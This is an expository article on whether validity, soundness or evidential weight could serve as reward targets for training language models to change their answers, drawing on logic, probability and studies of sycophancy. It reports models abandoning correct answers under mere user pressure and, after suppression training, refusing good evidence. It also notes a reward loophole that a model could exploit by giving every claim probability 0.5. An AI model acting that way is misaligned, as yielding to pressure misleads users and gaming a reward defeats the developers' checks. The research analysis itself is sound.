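# Validity, soundness and evidential weight as targets for training models to change their minds

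## Three ways an argument can be good, and why a correct answer is a fourth thing

Validity, soundness and evidential weight are three standards for judging arguments. In deductive logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if its premises are also true. Evidential weight, a concept from probability theory, is how much an argument should raise a hearer's confidence in its conclusion. Developers want language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to change their answers when a user offers a good reason and otherwise keep them. Any of the three standards could be the *target* of training, meaning the property that earns a reply its reward. Developers usually reward a correct final answer instead, which is easier to check.

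Suppose a user asks a model whether the platypus lays eggs or bears live young. The model answers, the user objects, and the model either keeps its answer or revises it. A change in the answer, or in the probability the model gives it, is an *update*. Some objections include reasons. An objection that consists only of disagreement, insistence or a claim to be an expert is *pressure*.

Models change their answers in response to both pressure and evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models questions from four datasets. Then either the user proposed a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?", or the model received a reference note that supported the right answer. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned a correct answer under pressure alone 70.5% of the time, on average, and corrected a wrong one after the note 60.7% of the time.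 For Qwen3-8B, the most pressure-resistant of the four, the figures were 17.1% and 53.7%.

### Sycophancy and overcorrection

After a model's initial training on general text, developers shape its behaviour mainly by three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies the developers selected. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model is trained on pairs of replies to the same prompt and learns to favour the one marked as better. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to write replies like those that earned high rewards.

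*Sycophancy* is giving way to a user's view further than the reasons supplied warrant, and it is usually blamed on preference data. Human raters compare two replies, and developers fit a reward to those comparisons, so that the gap between two replies' rewards predicts which one a rater would pick. If raters lean towards replies that agree with the user, agreement earns a higher reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out what happens when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then maximizes such a reward. In its idealized account, training multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the optimization, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time before this training, and every agreeing reply scores one point more than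 every correction. After training, it will agree about 40% of the time at β = 1 and about 65% at β = 2. A model that agreed only 1% of the time before training would still be under 3% at β = 1, so the effect is strongest where the model was unsure to begin with.

Researchers disagree about how much real sycophancy arises this way. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small models whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. On each of three benchmarks, the models showed at least 92% as much sycophancy after supervised fine-tuning as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. But a sizable part of the fine-tuning text came from larger models that had gone through preference training, so the small models may have picked up raters' tastes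 indirectly during fine-tuning.

The obvious remedy for sycophancy is to train the model to hold its ground, but this can make it too stubborn, a problem known as *overcorrection*. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 cases in which a model had answered wrongly and added a tentative suggestion of the right answer from the user. Three models of about seven billion parameters accepted the suggestion in 27.4% to 46.7% of cases after fine-tuning on examples of disagreement with mistaken users, and in 60.9% to 75.2% when they were instead told to think step by step. There is no figure for the models with neither the fine-tuning nor the instruction, so it is uncertain how much the fine-tuning lowered acceptance.

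Ma and colleagues found a similar loss when the model did receive evidence for the user's view. They used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B to keep correct answers under pressure. This cut its rate of yielding on a set of fact-checking questions by 32.9 points, but it also made the model much less likely to correct itself when given good evidence. Corrections fell by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference note and by 48.9 points when the user presented it as an opinion. On questions about little-known people and things, however, the same method cut yielding by 41.9 points and raised corrections by about ten points.

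Training that treats all objections alike is therefore likely to make a model change its mind too readily or too rarely, so the training signal has to depend on which objections deserve a change of mind. Sorting objections by whether they contain a reason is a start, but a rough one. The experiments in *Room to Reconsider* (2026) suggest that a challenge with no information in it can prompt a model to correct itself, provided the model has room to reason before it answers again. The model then finds the reasons itself by reconsidering the question.

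### What makes an argument good

In philosophy, an argument is a set of statements, the *premises*, that serve as grounds for affirming another statement, the *conclusion* (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Deductive and Inductive Arguments*). "You're wrong, look again" is not an argument because it has no premises. "It's a monotreme, and those lay eggs" is one, even though the speaker leaves the conclusion unstated.

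An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, the premises are that every toaster is made of gold and that anything made of gold can travel through time, and the conclusion is that every toaster can travel through time. This argument is valid even though both premises are absurd. On the dominant view among logicians, validity depends only on form, here "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C", which a reader can check without knowing anything about toasters. An argument can also be invalid when its premises and conclusion are all true. Another example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that John Paul II is a pope because all popes live at the Vatican and he lives there. The premises and conclusion were all true in his lifetime, but the argument is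 invalid because a Swiss Guard could also live at the Vatican without being a pope.

A *sound* argument is valid and has premises that are all true. Its conclusion is always true, because a valid argument with true premises can't have a false conclusion. An unsound argument can also have a true conclusion, so finding a flaw in an argument doesn't show that its conclusion is false.

Many arguments people make in conversation are not valid and are not meant to be. A user who cites a survey or a pattern in past cases gives premises that make the conclusion more probable without guaranteeing it. Philosophers call many such arguments inductive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* represents the strength of the support as the conditional probability of the conclusion given the premises.

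That single number can mislead, however, because it may conflate two things that *Probability and Inductive Logic* (Eagle, 2023) distinguishes. Overall support is the probability of the conclusion given all the evidence, while incremental support is how much a piece of evidence raises that probability. Suppose someone holds one ticket in a draw of a thousand and learns that the ticket is blue. The probability that the ticket loses is 99.9% both before and after this news, so the overall support is high but the colour provides no incremental support.

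*Evidential weight* is how far an argument should shift the odds of its conclusion for a hearer with given background knowledge. The likelihood ratio measures this weight by dividing the probability of encountering the argument if the conclusion is true by the probability of encountering it if the conclusion is false.

Evidential weight is defined "for a hearer" because the same words can carry great weight for one person and none for another, whereas a valid or sound argument is valid or sound for everyone. The weight can also depend on who is speaking. Ma and colleagues gave their models the same note either as a reference or as something the user thought, and in all four models the user's version produced fewer corrections (40.0% against 53.7% for Qwen3-8B). If soundness is the standard, that gap is a mistake, because the content is identical, but if evidential weight is the standard,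 some gap may be reasonable, because a reference note is more likely to be accurate than a stranger's opinion.

### Four arguments about the platypus

The platypus is a mammal that lays eggs. It and the echidnas are the only living members of the monotreme order, and no other mammals lay eggs. Four users might argue about it as follows.

1. All monotremes lay eggs, and the platypus is a monotreme, so the platypus lays eggs.
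2. All mammals bear live young, and the platypus is a mammal, so the platypus bears live young.
3. Over 99% of mammal species bear live young, and the platypus is a mammal, so the platypus probably bears live young.
4. "Platypus" begins with the same letter as "penguin", and penguins lay eggs, so the platypus lays eggs.

An argument's weight depends on who hears it, so the table assumes a particular hearer. This hearer knows that the platypus is a mammal and that some mammals lay eggs, but not how many do or whether the platypus is one of them. The hearer accepts what people state as fact unless it conflicts with something the hearer already knows.

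| Argument | Valid? | Sound? | Weighty for this hearer? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1) Monotremes lay eggs | Yes | Yes | Yes | True |
| (2) All mammals bear live young | Yes | No | No | False |
| (3) Over 99% of mammal species bear live young | No | No | Yes | False |
| (4) Same first letter as "penguin" | No | No | No | True |

Argument (1) meets every target, so a developer could train on any number of arguments like it without learning which target the reward was tracking. The other three arguments each meet some targets but not others.

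Argument (2) has the same form as (1): everything of a certain kind has a certain property, the platypus is of that kind, so the platypus has the property. A judge who looked only at form would have to pass both, but the first premise of (2) is false. The hearer in the table knows that some mammals lay eggs and so gains nothing from (2). Someone who believed the premise would find the argument decisive and reach a false conclusion.

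Argument (3) is awkward because nobody has made a mistake. Both premises are true. The argument is invalid because "over 99%" leaves room for exceptions, as the word "probably" indicates. The claim marked false in the table is that the platypus bears live young. Someone who knows only that the animal is a mammal should become much more confident in that claim, and will be wrong through bad luck.

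Argument (3) loses its weight once the hearer learns that the platypus is a monotreme and that monotremes lay eggs, because the statistic about mammals in general no longer bears on the question. New information cannot defeat a valid argument in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021), deductive validity is typically monotonic, which means that adding a premise to a valid argument never makes it invalid. The conclusion of (1) still follows whatever premises are added, although a false one would make the argument unsound.

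Someone labeling training data can't tell from the text of (3) alone whether a model should update on it, because that depends on what the model has already learned about the platypus. A large model has almost certainly learned that platypuses lay eggs, so (3) has almost no weight for it.

Argument (4) has true premises and a true conclusion, but the premises don't support the conclusion. "Pig" begins with the same letter, and pigs don't lay eggs. A model that switched from "live young" to "lays eggs" because of (4) would have moved from a wrong answer to a right one without a good reason.

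Argument (3) is a good argument for a false conclusion, and argument (4) is a bad argument for a true one. Both are *off-diagonal* cases in a grid with good and bad arguments along one side and true and false conclusions along the other. Good arguments for true conclusions and bad arguments for false ones sit on the diagonal, where it hardly matters which property the training rewards. Argument (2) is off the diagonal for a judge who considers only validity, but on it for a judge who also checks the premises.

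### The correct answer

"Valid", "sound" and "weighty" describe an argument. "True", in the last column of the table, describes the conclusion, and the platypus would lay eggs even if nobody had ever argued about it. A *correctness reward* depends only on whether the model's final answer is right. It is appealing because a developer with an answer key can compute it without judging the argument, and on the diagonal its results are much the same as those of a reward for good reasoning.

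Much of the research on sycophancy, by design or by default, pairs good reasons only with right answers and bad reasons only with wrong ones. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, the notes always support the right answer and the pressure always pushes towards a wrong one, so "rational updating" always means moving to the right answer. They acknowledge leaving out false and conflicting evidence. Their results therefore cannot distinguish a model that follows good reasons from one that takes any note as a cue to reconsider and then reaches the right answer.

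The suggestions that Beigi and colleagues call "valid user corrections" are valid only in the sense that they are correct. The user names the right answer, adds "I am not sure", and gives no premises, so there is no argument that could be logically valid. A tentative guess from a stranger has some evidential weight, though often not much, and a model with fair grounds for its own answer might reasonably decline it. The low acceptance rates therefore reflect both real stubbornness and some refusals that would be acceptable if models were judged on how they respond to reasons.

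The same substitution appears in SycEval, one of the benchmarks that Yang and colleagues ran. It challenges a model with rebuttals that range from simple disagreement to claims with citations. It classes a change from a correct answer to an incorrect one as "regressive" and the reverse as "progressive". Yang and colleagues score only the regressive changes, reasoning that a progressive one is not clearly an error. Under this classification, a model that gave up "live young" because of the letter P would be in the same class as one that gave it up after learning about monotremes.

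## Rewarding a model for updating on valid arguments

Validity is the easiest of the three standards to check, because a computer program can often do it. Proof assistants such as Lean check proofs written in a formal language. They accept or reject a proof deterministically, as *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes, so developers can use the result directly as a pass-or-fail reward. Because no human rates the proof, raters' preference for agreement, one suspected source of sycophancy, can't affect the reward.

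Checking validity also takes no knowledge of the subject. A developer who rewarded reasoning about medicine and tax law by checking the facts would need an expert or an answer key for each field, but one prover works for both. A prover applies the same standard to welcome and unwelcome conclusions because it checks only the argument's form, whereas a judge who already believes a conclusion may pass a bad argument for it, a bias psychologists call the content effect. A model gets no reward for yielding to pressure, because pressure contains no argument to check.

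### From a user's message to a reward

Suppose a user offers argument (2): all mammals bear live young, and the platypus is a mammal, so the platypus bears live young. A program first translates this into logic. Let M stand for "the platypus is a mammal" and L for "the platypus bears live young". The first premise, applied to the platypus, becomes "if M then L", which logicians count as false only when M is true and L is false. A truth table then lists every combination of truth values for M and L.

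| M | L | Premise: if M then L | Premise: M | Conclusion: L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True | True |
| True | False | False | True | False |
| False | True | True | False | True |
| False | False | True | False | False |

Both premises are true only in the top row, and the conclusion is true there too, so the argument is valid.

Truth tables double in length with every added letter, so an argument with twenty letters needs more than a million rows. They also can't handle "all" when there is no limit on how many things it covers. For harder arguments, developers use automated solvers, which typically work by refutation. The solver searches for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If there is no such situation, the argument is valid, as with argument (2). Argument (3), the statistic about mammal species, is invalid because the platypus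 could be an exception.

The model then gives its own verdict and earns the reward if that verdict matches the solver's. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, go further and reward each step of a proof. Their models write each step as a conclusion, the earlier statements it depends on, and the rule of logic that connects them. A badly formatted step scores 0, and a well-formatted step whose conclusion doesn't follow scores 0.1. If the conclusion does follow, the step scores 0.3 when the model misapplied the rule or made no real progress, and 1.0 when it passes every check. Later steps can use a conclusion only after the solver has confirmed it. A correct final answer earns further credit for only the steps it depends on.

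Zhang and colleagues report that this training made four models with seven to nine billion parameters more accurate on three sets of logic problems, and that their reasoning passed formal checks more often than that of models trained by rival methods. The problems come with premises already in logical notation, which the model has to take as given. So the results are good evidence that machine-checked rewards can teach deduction, but they don't bear on whether a model will revise its own opinion when a user reasons with it.

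*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) takes a similar approach in mathematics. Lean's feedback includes the places where a proof goes wrong, but it is difficult to convert that feedback into scores for the particular words the model wrote.

Users don't write in logical notation, so a developer who wanted to reward models for updating on valid arguments in conversation would need something to translate the arguments into logic, usually another language model. In *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment* (2025), a small model translates sentences into formulas, and an automated prover, Vampire, tests what follows from them. After initial training on 34,000 sentences paired with formulas, the translator still scored low at preserving which sentences follow from which.

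*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) lists the usual translation mistakes: writing "some" for "all", dropping a "not", or adding a clause that the sentence doesn't contain. The prover then gives a correct verdict on the wrong argument. A sentence can also have more than one correct translation, as up to 48% of sentences did in audits that the paper cites. Its example, "Every student read a book", can mean that each student read some book or that there is one book they all read. If Ann and Bob are students, only the second meaning implies that they read a book in common.

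Clark and Katz's system derives the possible readings of a sentence with a hand-built grammar of English and uses a solver to test whether the model's formula is equivalent to one of them. It accepts the formula if it finds a match, rejects it if it has tried every reading and none matches, and otherwise abstains. On benchmark sentences, its verdicts were almost always right when it didn't abstain. Its feedback raised the share of faulty translations that a language model could repair from 4.8% to 22.8%, and showing the model the closest reading raised it to 62.6%. Arguments in conversation are often less explicit than the benchmark sentences. For example, a reader of "It's a monotreme, and those lay eggs" has to work out what "it" and "those" refer to and supply the conclusion. A developer could discard every argument on which the system abstains, but the training data would then over-represent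 plainly worded arguments.

### Implication and inference

Suppose the translation is right and the model correctly reports that argument (2) is valid. The reward so far covers only that report. To train the model to change its mind, the developer also has to reward some relation between the verdict and the model's beliefs. The obvious candidate is to reward the model for believing the conclusion of a valid argument when it believes the premises.

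The philosopher Gilbert Harman (1984) gave the classic objection to this idea in *Logic and Reasoning*, where he argued that people confuse reasoning with proof. Reasoning revises beliefs, removing some as well as adding others, whereas logic concerns what follows from what. Modus ponens, the rule that "q" follows from "p" and "if p then q", has no exceptions. But a person who believes both premises shouldn't always come to believe "q". If "q" is absurd, or conflicts with other things they have good reason to believe, they may do better to give up one of the premises. A child who believes that all mammals bear live young, and then watches a platypus hatch from an egg, should give up that generalization.

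Harman also argued that minds are finite, so people shouldn't fill them with every trivial consequence of what they believe. And he thought that someone who discovers a contradiction in their beliefs, but can't see how to resolve it, may do best to isolate it and live with it for a while. The worry about trivial consequences has little force in conversation, because the user has already raised the conclusion. The point about contradictions is more serious, since a reward for resolving every conflict at once could push a model into hasty revisions. Harman still felt, "perhaps irrationally", that logic must have a special role in reasoning, but he couldn't say what it was.

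In a review of Harman's later book *Change in View*, Feldman (1989) defended a weaker principle, that people should believe the obvious consequences of what they believe. Harman had objected that any implication breaks down into obvious steps, so the principle would oblige people to believe even the remotest consequences. Feldman replied that the principle covers the consequences of what a person does believe, not of what they ought to believe. Someone who believes P but hasn't yet drawn the obvious conclusion Q has no duty to believe what follows obviously from Q alone. This deals with remote consequences, but under the principle the child with the platypus should still believe that platypuses bear live young, which is false but follows obviously from what the child believes.

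In 2004 the philosopher John MacFarlane classified the possible principles linking validity to belief, which he called bridge principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* explains his scheme. The principles differ in strength (a person ought to, may, or has a reason to), in whether they concern believing the conclusion or only not disbelieving it, and in how much of the sentence the "ought" governs. Combining these options gives eighteen principles, two of which matter most here.

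- *The acceptance rule:* if you believe the premises, you ought to believe the conclusion.
- *The coherence rule:* you ought not to believe the premises and also disbelieve the conclusion.

The acceptance rule applies the "ought" only to the conclusion. It treats the premises as settled, so the child who believes them has to believe that platypuses bear live young. The coherence rule applies the "ought" to the combination of attitudes towards the premises and the conclusion, so the child can comply by believing the conclusion, giving up a premise, or suspending judgement about the conclusion. Suspending judgement complies because disbelieving a claim means thinking it false, not merely failing to believe it.

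The two rules also suggest scoring a model at different moments. The acceptance rule can work as an instruction to change one's beliefs, so that anyone who believes the premises now should believe the conclusion shortly afterwards. The coherence rule is more naturally a test of someone's beliefs at a single moment, and it doesn't direct them to make any particular inference. A developer who adopted the coherence rule would score the model's beliefs after its reply, with no extra reward for moving towards the user's conclusion.

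Long arguments cause trouble even for the coherence rule. Someone who writes a carefully researched book may believe each of its claims but, knowing that such books always contain mistakes, disbelieve that all of them are true. The claims together entail that all of them are true, so the writer is being sensible but breaking the coherence rule. MacFarlane accepted this as an unavoidable conflict between two obligations. Hartry Field, a philosopher of logic, proposed a principle that avoids the conflict by replacing belief and disbelief with degrees of belief. It relies on a theorem about how uncertainty accumulates in an argument.

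### Adams's bound

The uncertainty of a claim is the probability that it is false. The theorem states that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. Patrick Suppes established it in 1966, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), and the philosopher Ernest Adams built a theory of uncertain reasoning around it. The proof is short. The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability that at least one premise is false can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities of being false. For an argument with premises A₁ to Aₙ and conclusion C, this means:

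P(C) ≥ P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) − (n − 1)

Field's principle is that a person's degrees of belief ought to satisfy this inequality. If two premises each have a probability of 0.9, and so an uncertainty of 0.1, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 0.2 and its probability is at least 0.8. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, illustrates the theorem with premises at 0.9 and 0.8, represented by two matches of those lengths lying lengthwise in a matchbox of length 1. The matches must overlap by at least 0.7, and the overlap represents the probability that both premises are true.

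Suppose a model gives each premise of argument (2) a probability of 0.9 but gives only 0.1 to its conclusion, that the platypus bears live young. The conclusion should get at least 0.8, so at least one of the three numbers has to change. The table shows four ways to change them.

| Response | All mammals bear live young | The platypus is a mammal | The platypus bears live young |
|---|---|---|---|
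| No change (incoherent) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Accept the conclusion | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Doubt the generalization | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Doubt that it is a mammal | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Doubt everything a little | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

All four satisfy the bound exactly, so logic doesn't favour any of them. Anyone who knows about monotremes will choose to doubt the generalization, but that choice depends on knowledge of zoology.

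The bound also shows that the author of the book can be consistent. A hundred claims at 0.99 each have uncertainties that add up to one, so the author can consistently give the claim that all of them are true a probability as low as zero. Adams and Levine show in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* that no tighter bound holds in general. If an argument's premises are consistent with one another and it needs every one of them, the conclusion's uncertainty can be as high as the full sum, so ten such premises at 0.9 guarantee no minimum probability for the conclusion.

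A reward based on the simple sum would have a loophole. Suppose the user's argument also includes an irrelevant premise, to which the model gives 0.3. The uncertainties of the three premises now add up to 0.9, so the conclusion needs a probability of only 0.1, and the model's original numbers pass. Adams and Levine's refined version of the theorem closes the loophole by weighting each premise by how essential it is. Irrelevant premises get a weight of zero, and premises that back one another up get partial weights. In one of their examples, 629 of 1,000 people in a telephone survey report being Democrats. A single false report could make "exactly 629 are Democrats" false, but "at least 600 are Democrats" would still be true with 29 false reports.

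*Reasoning from uncertain premises* (1997) cites earlier studies in which participants hesitated to accept the conclusion of a valid argument as certain when one premise was doubtful. They typically linked their doubt about the conclusion to their doubt about the premises.

### Rewarding coherence without rewarding acceptance

Harman's objection and Adams's bound together suggest that validity can justify rewarding coherence but not acceptance. The part about acceptance is right except where something else has settled the premises, as in an exercise that stipulates them. Suppose someone looking for Ann is sure that she is either at the museum or at a concert, and then learns from a reliable source that she isn't at the museum. They should conclude that she is at the concert, but the source's reliability matters as much here as the form of the argument, and a validity check doesn't test it.

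The philosopher Niko Kolodny denies that people have any reason to be coherent for its own sake. On his view, someone who believes both "p" and "not p" has gone wrong because the evidence can't support both. They could restore coherence by dropping whichever belief the evidence supports, but that would be no improvement. John Broome points out that Kolodny's argument assumes the evidence never leaves someone free to believe either one.

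Even if Kolodny is right, incoherence remains a reliable sign of a mistake. If a model's probabilities break Adams's bound, they can't all belong to one consistent set, so at least one must be wrong. A developer can detect this without knowing anything about platypuses, and doesn't have to tell the model which belief to drop. Steinberger (2018), in *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, argues that the debate over Harman conflates different questions, such as whether logic gives a reasoner directives and whether it provides a standard for assessing one. A training reward is an assessment, so it can penalize incoherent beliefs even if logic is a poor guide to repairing them.

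The inference therefore holds, but a reward for coherence would be the same for all four coherent responses in the table, including the one in which the model accepts the user's false conclusion. If earlier training has left the model inclined to agree, it will probably make its beliefs coherent by agreeing, and the reward won't discourage this. A model could also avoid all conflict by giving every claim a probability of 0.5. Two or more premises at 0.5 place no constraint on the conclusion, and a single premise at 0.5 requires only that the conclusion be at least 0.5, so the model would satisfy the bound for any argument with at least one premise while giving users no information. To prevent this, the developer would also need to reward accurate probabilities, which requires knowing the facts.

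### Arguments that are not deductive

A reward for validity also leaves out most of the reasons people give each other. *Conductive Argumentation, Degrees of Confidence, and the Communication of Uncertainty* (2014) repeats a long-standing complaint from scholars of everyday argument that validity is all or nothing, while inductive arguments vary in strength.

Argument (3) fails the solver's test in the same way as argument (4), about the first letter of "penguin". A model trained only on the solver's verdicts would get no signal to treat them differently. Adams's bound doesn't help, because it applies only to valid arguments. Edgington illustrates this with two cases. Someone who thinks Mary is 90% likely to get a higher mark than John in a test, and John is 80% likely to get a higher mark than Sue, must think Mary is at least 70% likely to get a higher mark than Sue. But if the predictions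 are about who will beat whom at tennis, they can consistently put Mary's chance of beating Sue at zero, because Mary could beat John, John could beat Sue, and Sue could still beat Mary. Most people would nevertheless take the first two predictions as some reason to favour Mary over Sue.

Defenders of validity can reply that such arguments leave a premise unstated. Argument (3) becomes valid when we add the premise "if over 99% of mammal species bear live young and the platypus is a mammal, then the platypus bears live young". Any doubt about the inference then becomes doubt about the new premise. *Uncertain Inferences and Uncertain Conclusions* shows that we can in principle move all of an argument's uncertainty into its premises this way, but argues against doing so, partly because people don't argue like that.

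The problem is worse for a training reward, because the same kind of addition can make any argument valid. Argument (4) needs only "if 'platypus' begins with the same letter as 'penguin' and penguins lay eggs, then the platypus lays eggs". Every argument then passes the check, and the model's response should depend on how probable the added premise is, which a prover can't determine. If "if" has its truth-table meaning, the additions even make the weaker argument sound and the stronger one unsound. The premise added to (4), which argues from the first letter, is true because the platypus does lay eggs, while the premise added to (3), which argues from statistics, is false.

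A more modest reply is to treat the solver's failure to find an entailment as inconclusive. The developer would then apply the reward only where the speaker claims that the conclusion must follow, as in a mathematical proof or an argument about what a program will output. This keeps the advantages of the machine check, but a person or another model has to separate the deductive arguments from the rest, and users rarely label theirs. Argument (3) would receive neither reward nor penalty, so the model would have to learn how to respond to it from some other signal.

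## Rewarding a model for updating on sound arguments

Argument (2), which concludes that the platypus bears live young, passes a validity check despite its false first premise. A model rewarded for updating on sound arguments would get no reward for being persuaded by it. A model that changed its answers only in response to sound arguments would never replace a right answer with a wrong one, because sound arguments always have true conclusions.

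Johnson (1998), in *The Problem Of Truth For Theories Of Argument*, traces the requirement that an argument have true premises to Aristotle, and notes that people routinely criticize arguments for having an untrue premise. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, describe automated fact-checkers that apply the same standard. These systems translate a claim into logical formulas and count it as supported if it follows from verified statements.

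Checking premises should prevent failures like one in *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026). A model dates America's first train to 1830 and keeps that answer when a persuader merely disagrees. It switches to another date after the persuader cites a 2022 white paper supposedly endorsed by a Harvard department. A developer who rewarded soundness would check that the white paper exists before deciding whether to reward the switch.

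### Checking the premises

A developer could check an argument in three steps. First, a program, usually a language model, splits the user's message into premises and a conclusion, adding any unstated premises. It then compares each premise with a source the developer trusts, such as an encyclopedia. Finally, a solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises. In argument (2), the source confirms that the platypus is a mammal but not that all mammals bear live young, so the argument fails the check even if its conclusion follows.

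*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system that checks a model's own reasoning instead of a user's argument. A language model translates each step into logic, and a solver tests whether the step follows from what came before. If it doesn't, the language model looks in the question, a source document or common sense for a premise that fills the gap. For example, "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023" doesn't follow from his birth in 2005 until the system adds that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. A language model can then judge whether each added premise is acceptable. The table gives the results on three sets of questions.

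| Questions | Answers that were correct | Reasoning that passed the check | Correct answers among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% |
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% |
| Tax law (SARA) | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% |

On the tax questions, only about one correct answer in six came with reasoning that passed. Some answers that passed were wrong (last column), and a sound argument can't have a false conclusion, so some translations or premises were probably wrong. On the biomedical questions, an answer that passed was barely more likely to be correct than any other. The system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and a newer one might do better. The verdicts were still useful for training. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on them, it produced logically consistent reasoning more often, a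 relative increase of 18%, without losing accuracy on the legal and biomedical questions.

When the system couldn't add premises, it passed only 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6% of the reasoning. People also leave out premises when they argue, so a checker of users' arguments would have to supply many of them. Adding the right premise can make any argument valid, so the verdict would depend mostly on the premise check. For argument (4), about the letter P, the program might add that animals whose names share a first letter reproduce in the same way, and the judge would have to reject that premise.

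Each step can go wrong. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) studies the first step, splitting an argument into claims and the links between them. A language model reviewed 112 arguments that people had already split. It caught nearly all the structural errors that the researchers had inserted, but it also objected to correct versions and gave different verdicts on identical input. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a verifier that judged all 42 of its test cases correctly but still failed in use, because the model it was checking had given it the wrong subproblems. In *VeryTrace* (2026), a program recalculates any arithmetic, but a language model has to judge assumptions and deductions in ordinary language.

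A method that checks premises against a source needs a rule for premises the source doesn't cover. The method in *Don't Let It Hallucinate* (2025) searches a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as links between things, and flags a user's question as resting on a false premise only if it finds a contradiction. That rule could fail to flag the white paper, since a database is unlikely to record that a document doesn't exist. A rule that accepts only what the source confirms would reject most of what users say about their own lives.

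A small error is also enough to make an argument unsound. Johnson imagines an argument for helping to heal the earth that opens by saying that all major cities celebrated the New Year with fireworks. If Tokyo and Madrid didn't, the argument is unsound, but a rational reader needn't reject it. A developer could drop premises that the conclusion doesn't need, but would first have to identify them.

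### Why soundness usually agrees with the answer key

Suppose the developer has an answer key and compares a reward for soundness with a reward for correctness. An argument can be sound or unsound and its conclusion true or false, but a sound argument can't have a false conclusion.

| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | Both rewards favour accepting it | Impossible |
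| Unsound argument | Only the correctness reward favours accepting it | Neither reward favours accepting it |

Whenever the soundness reward favours accepting a conclusion, the correctness reward does too, because a sound argument always has a true conclusion. The two differ only when the argument is unsound and the conclusion is true, as in argument (4). Under the soundness target, no argument for a false conclusion counts as good, which removes half of the off-diagonal cases. Argument (3), the statistic about mammal species, counts only as unsound. Since the answer key is enough to show that any argument for a false conclusion is unsound, checking the premises adds information only when the conclusion is true.

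*Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes a logic puzzle that GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o both answered correctly, although GPT-3.5-Turbo's reasoning steps didn't support its conclusion. A reward for correctness would credit both models, but a reward for soundness would not credit GPT-3.5-Turbo.

How to score a model is less clear when it gives a wrong answer, hears an unsound argument for the right one and switches. A penalty would discourage the model from correcting its answer, and the argument may only have prompted it to recall what it already knew. The developer could instead reward a reply such as "Yes, it lays eggs, but the spelling has nothing to do with it", which requires scoring the model's stated reasons as well as its answer.

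Soundness could be more useful where no answer key exists. Confirming that the premises are true and entail the conclusion proves the conclusion, so the developer gets a correct answer they didn't have before. But the developer could then reward that answer directly.

### Facts the model could not have known

Allen (1997), in *Should We Assess the Basic Premises of an Argument*, imagines a murder trial in which the evidence against a man named White is his fingerprints on the weapon, a hidden video of the killing and a voluntary confession. The jury has strong reasons to believe this evidence, but it later proves false. Allen concludes that the argument was good for that jury at that time but did not support its conclusion, because false premises cannot support a conclusion.

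The philosopher Trudy Govier objected that if only arguments with true premises should convince people, then in many times and places people shouldn't be convinced by arguments at all. Allen replied that what makes an argument good is a separate question from when people should be convinced by it. His reply defends requiring true premises as a standard for arguments but not as a training target, because a reward for updating concerns when a model should be convinced.

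The same problem arises whenever a user reports something new. Suppose two users each tell a model that the museum is shut today, so Ann can't be visiting it, and only one of them is right. The messages are identical, but only one update would earn the reward. The model can learn at most, over many such cases, how often reports like these are true, which is closer to judging an update by the information available than by the soundness of the argument.

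### Circular arguments

"The platypus lays eggs, therefore the platypus lays eggs" is valid, and it is sound because its premise is true, but it gives nobody a reason to believe its conclusion. Philosophers call this begging the question. Johnson isn't sure that "p, therefore p" counts as an argument, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* has a subtler example from John Biro. All members of a committee are old Etonians (former pupils of Eton College), and Fortesque is a member, so Fortesque is an old Etonian. If the only way to establish the first premise is to look up every member's school, nobody can know it without already knowing that Fortesque went to Eton. But if a bylaw admits only old Etonians, the premise can be known without checking Fortesque's school, so the argument gives a reason to believe its conclusion.

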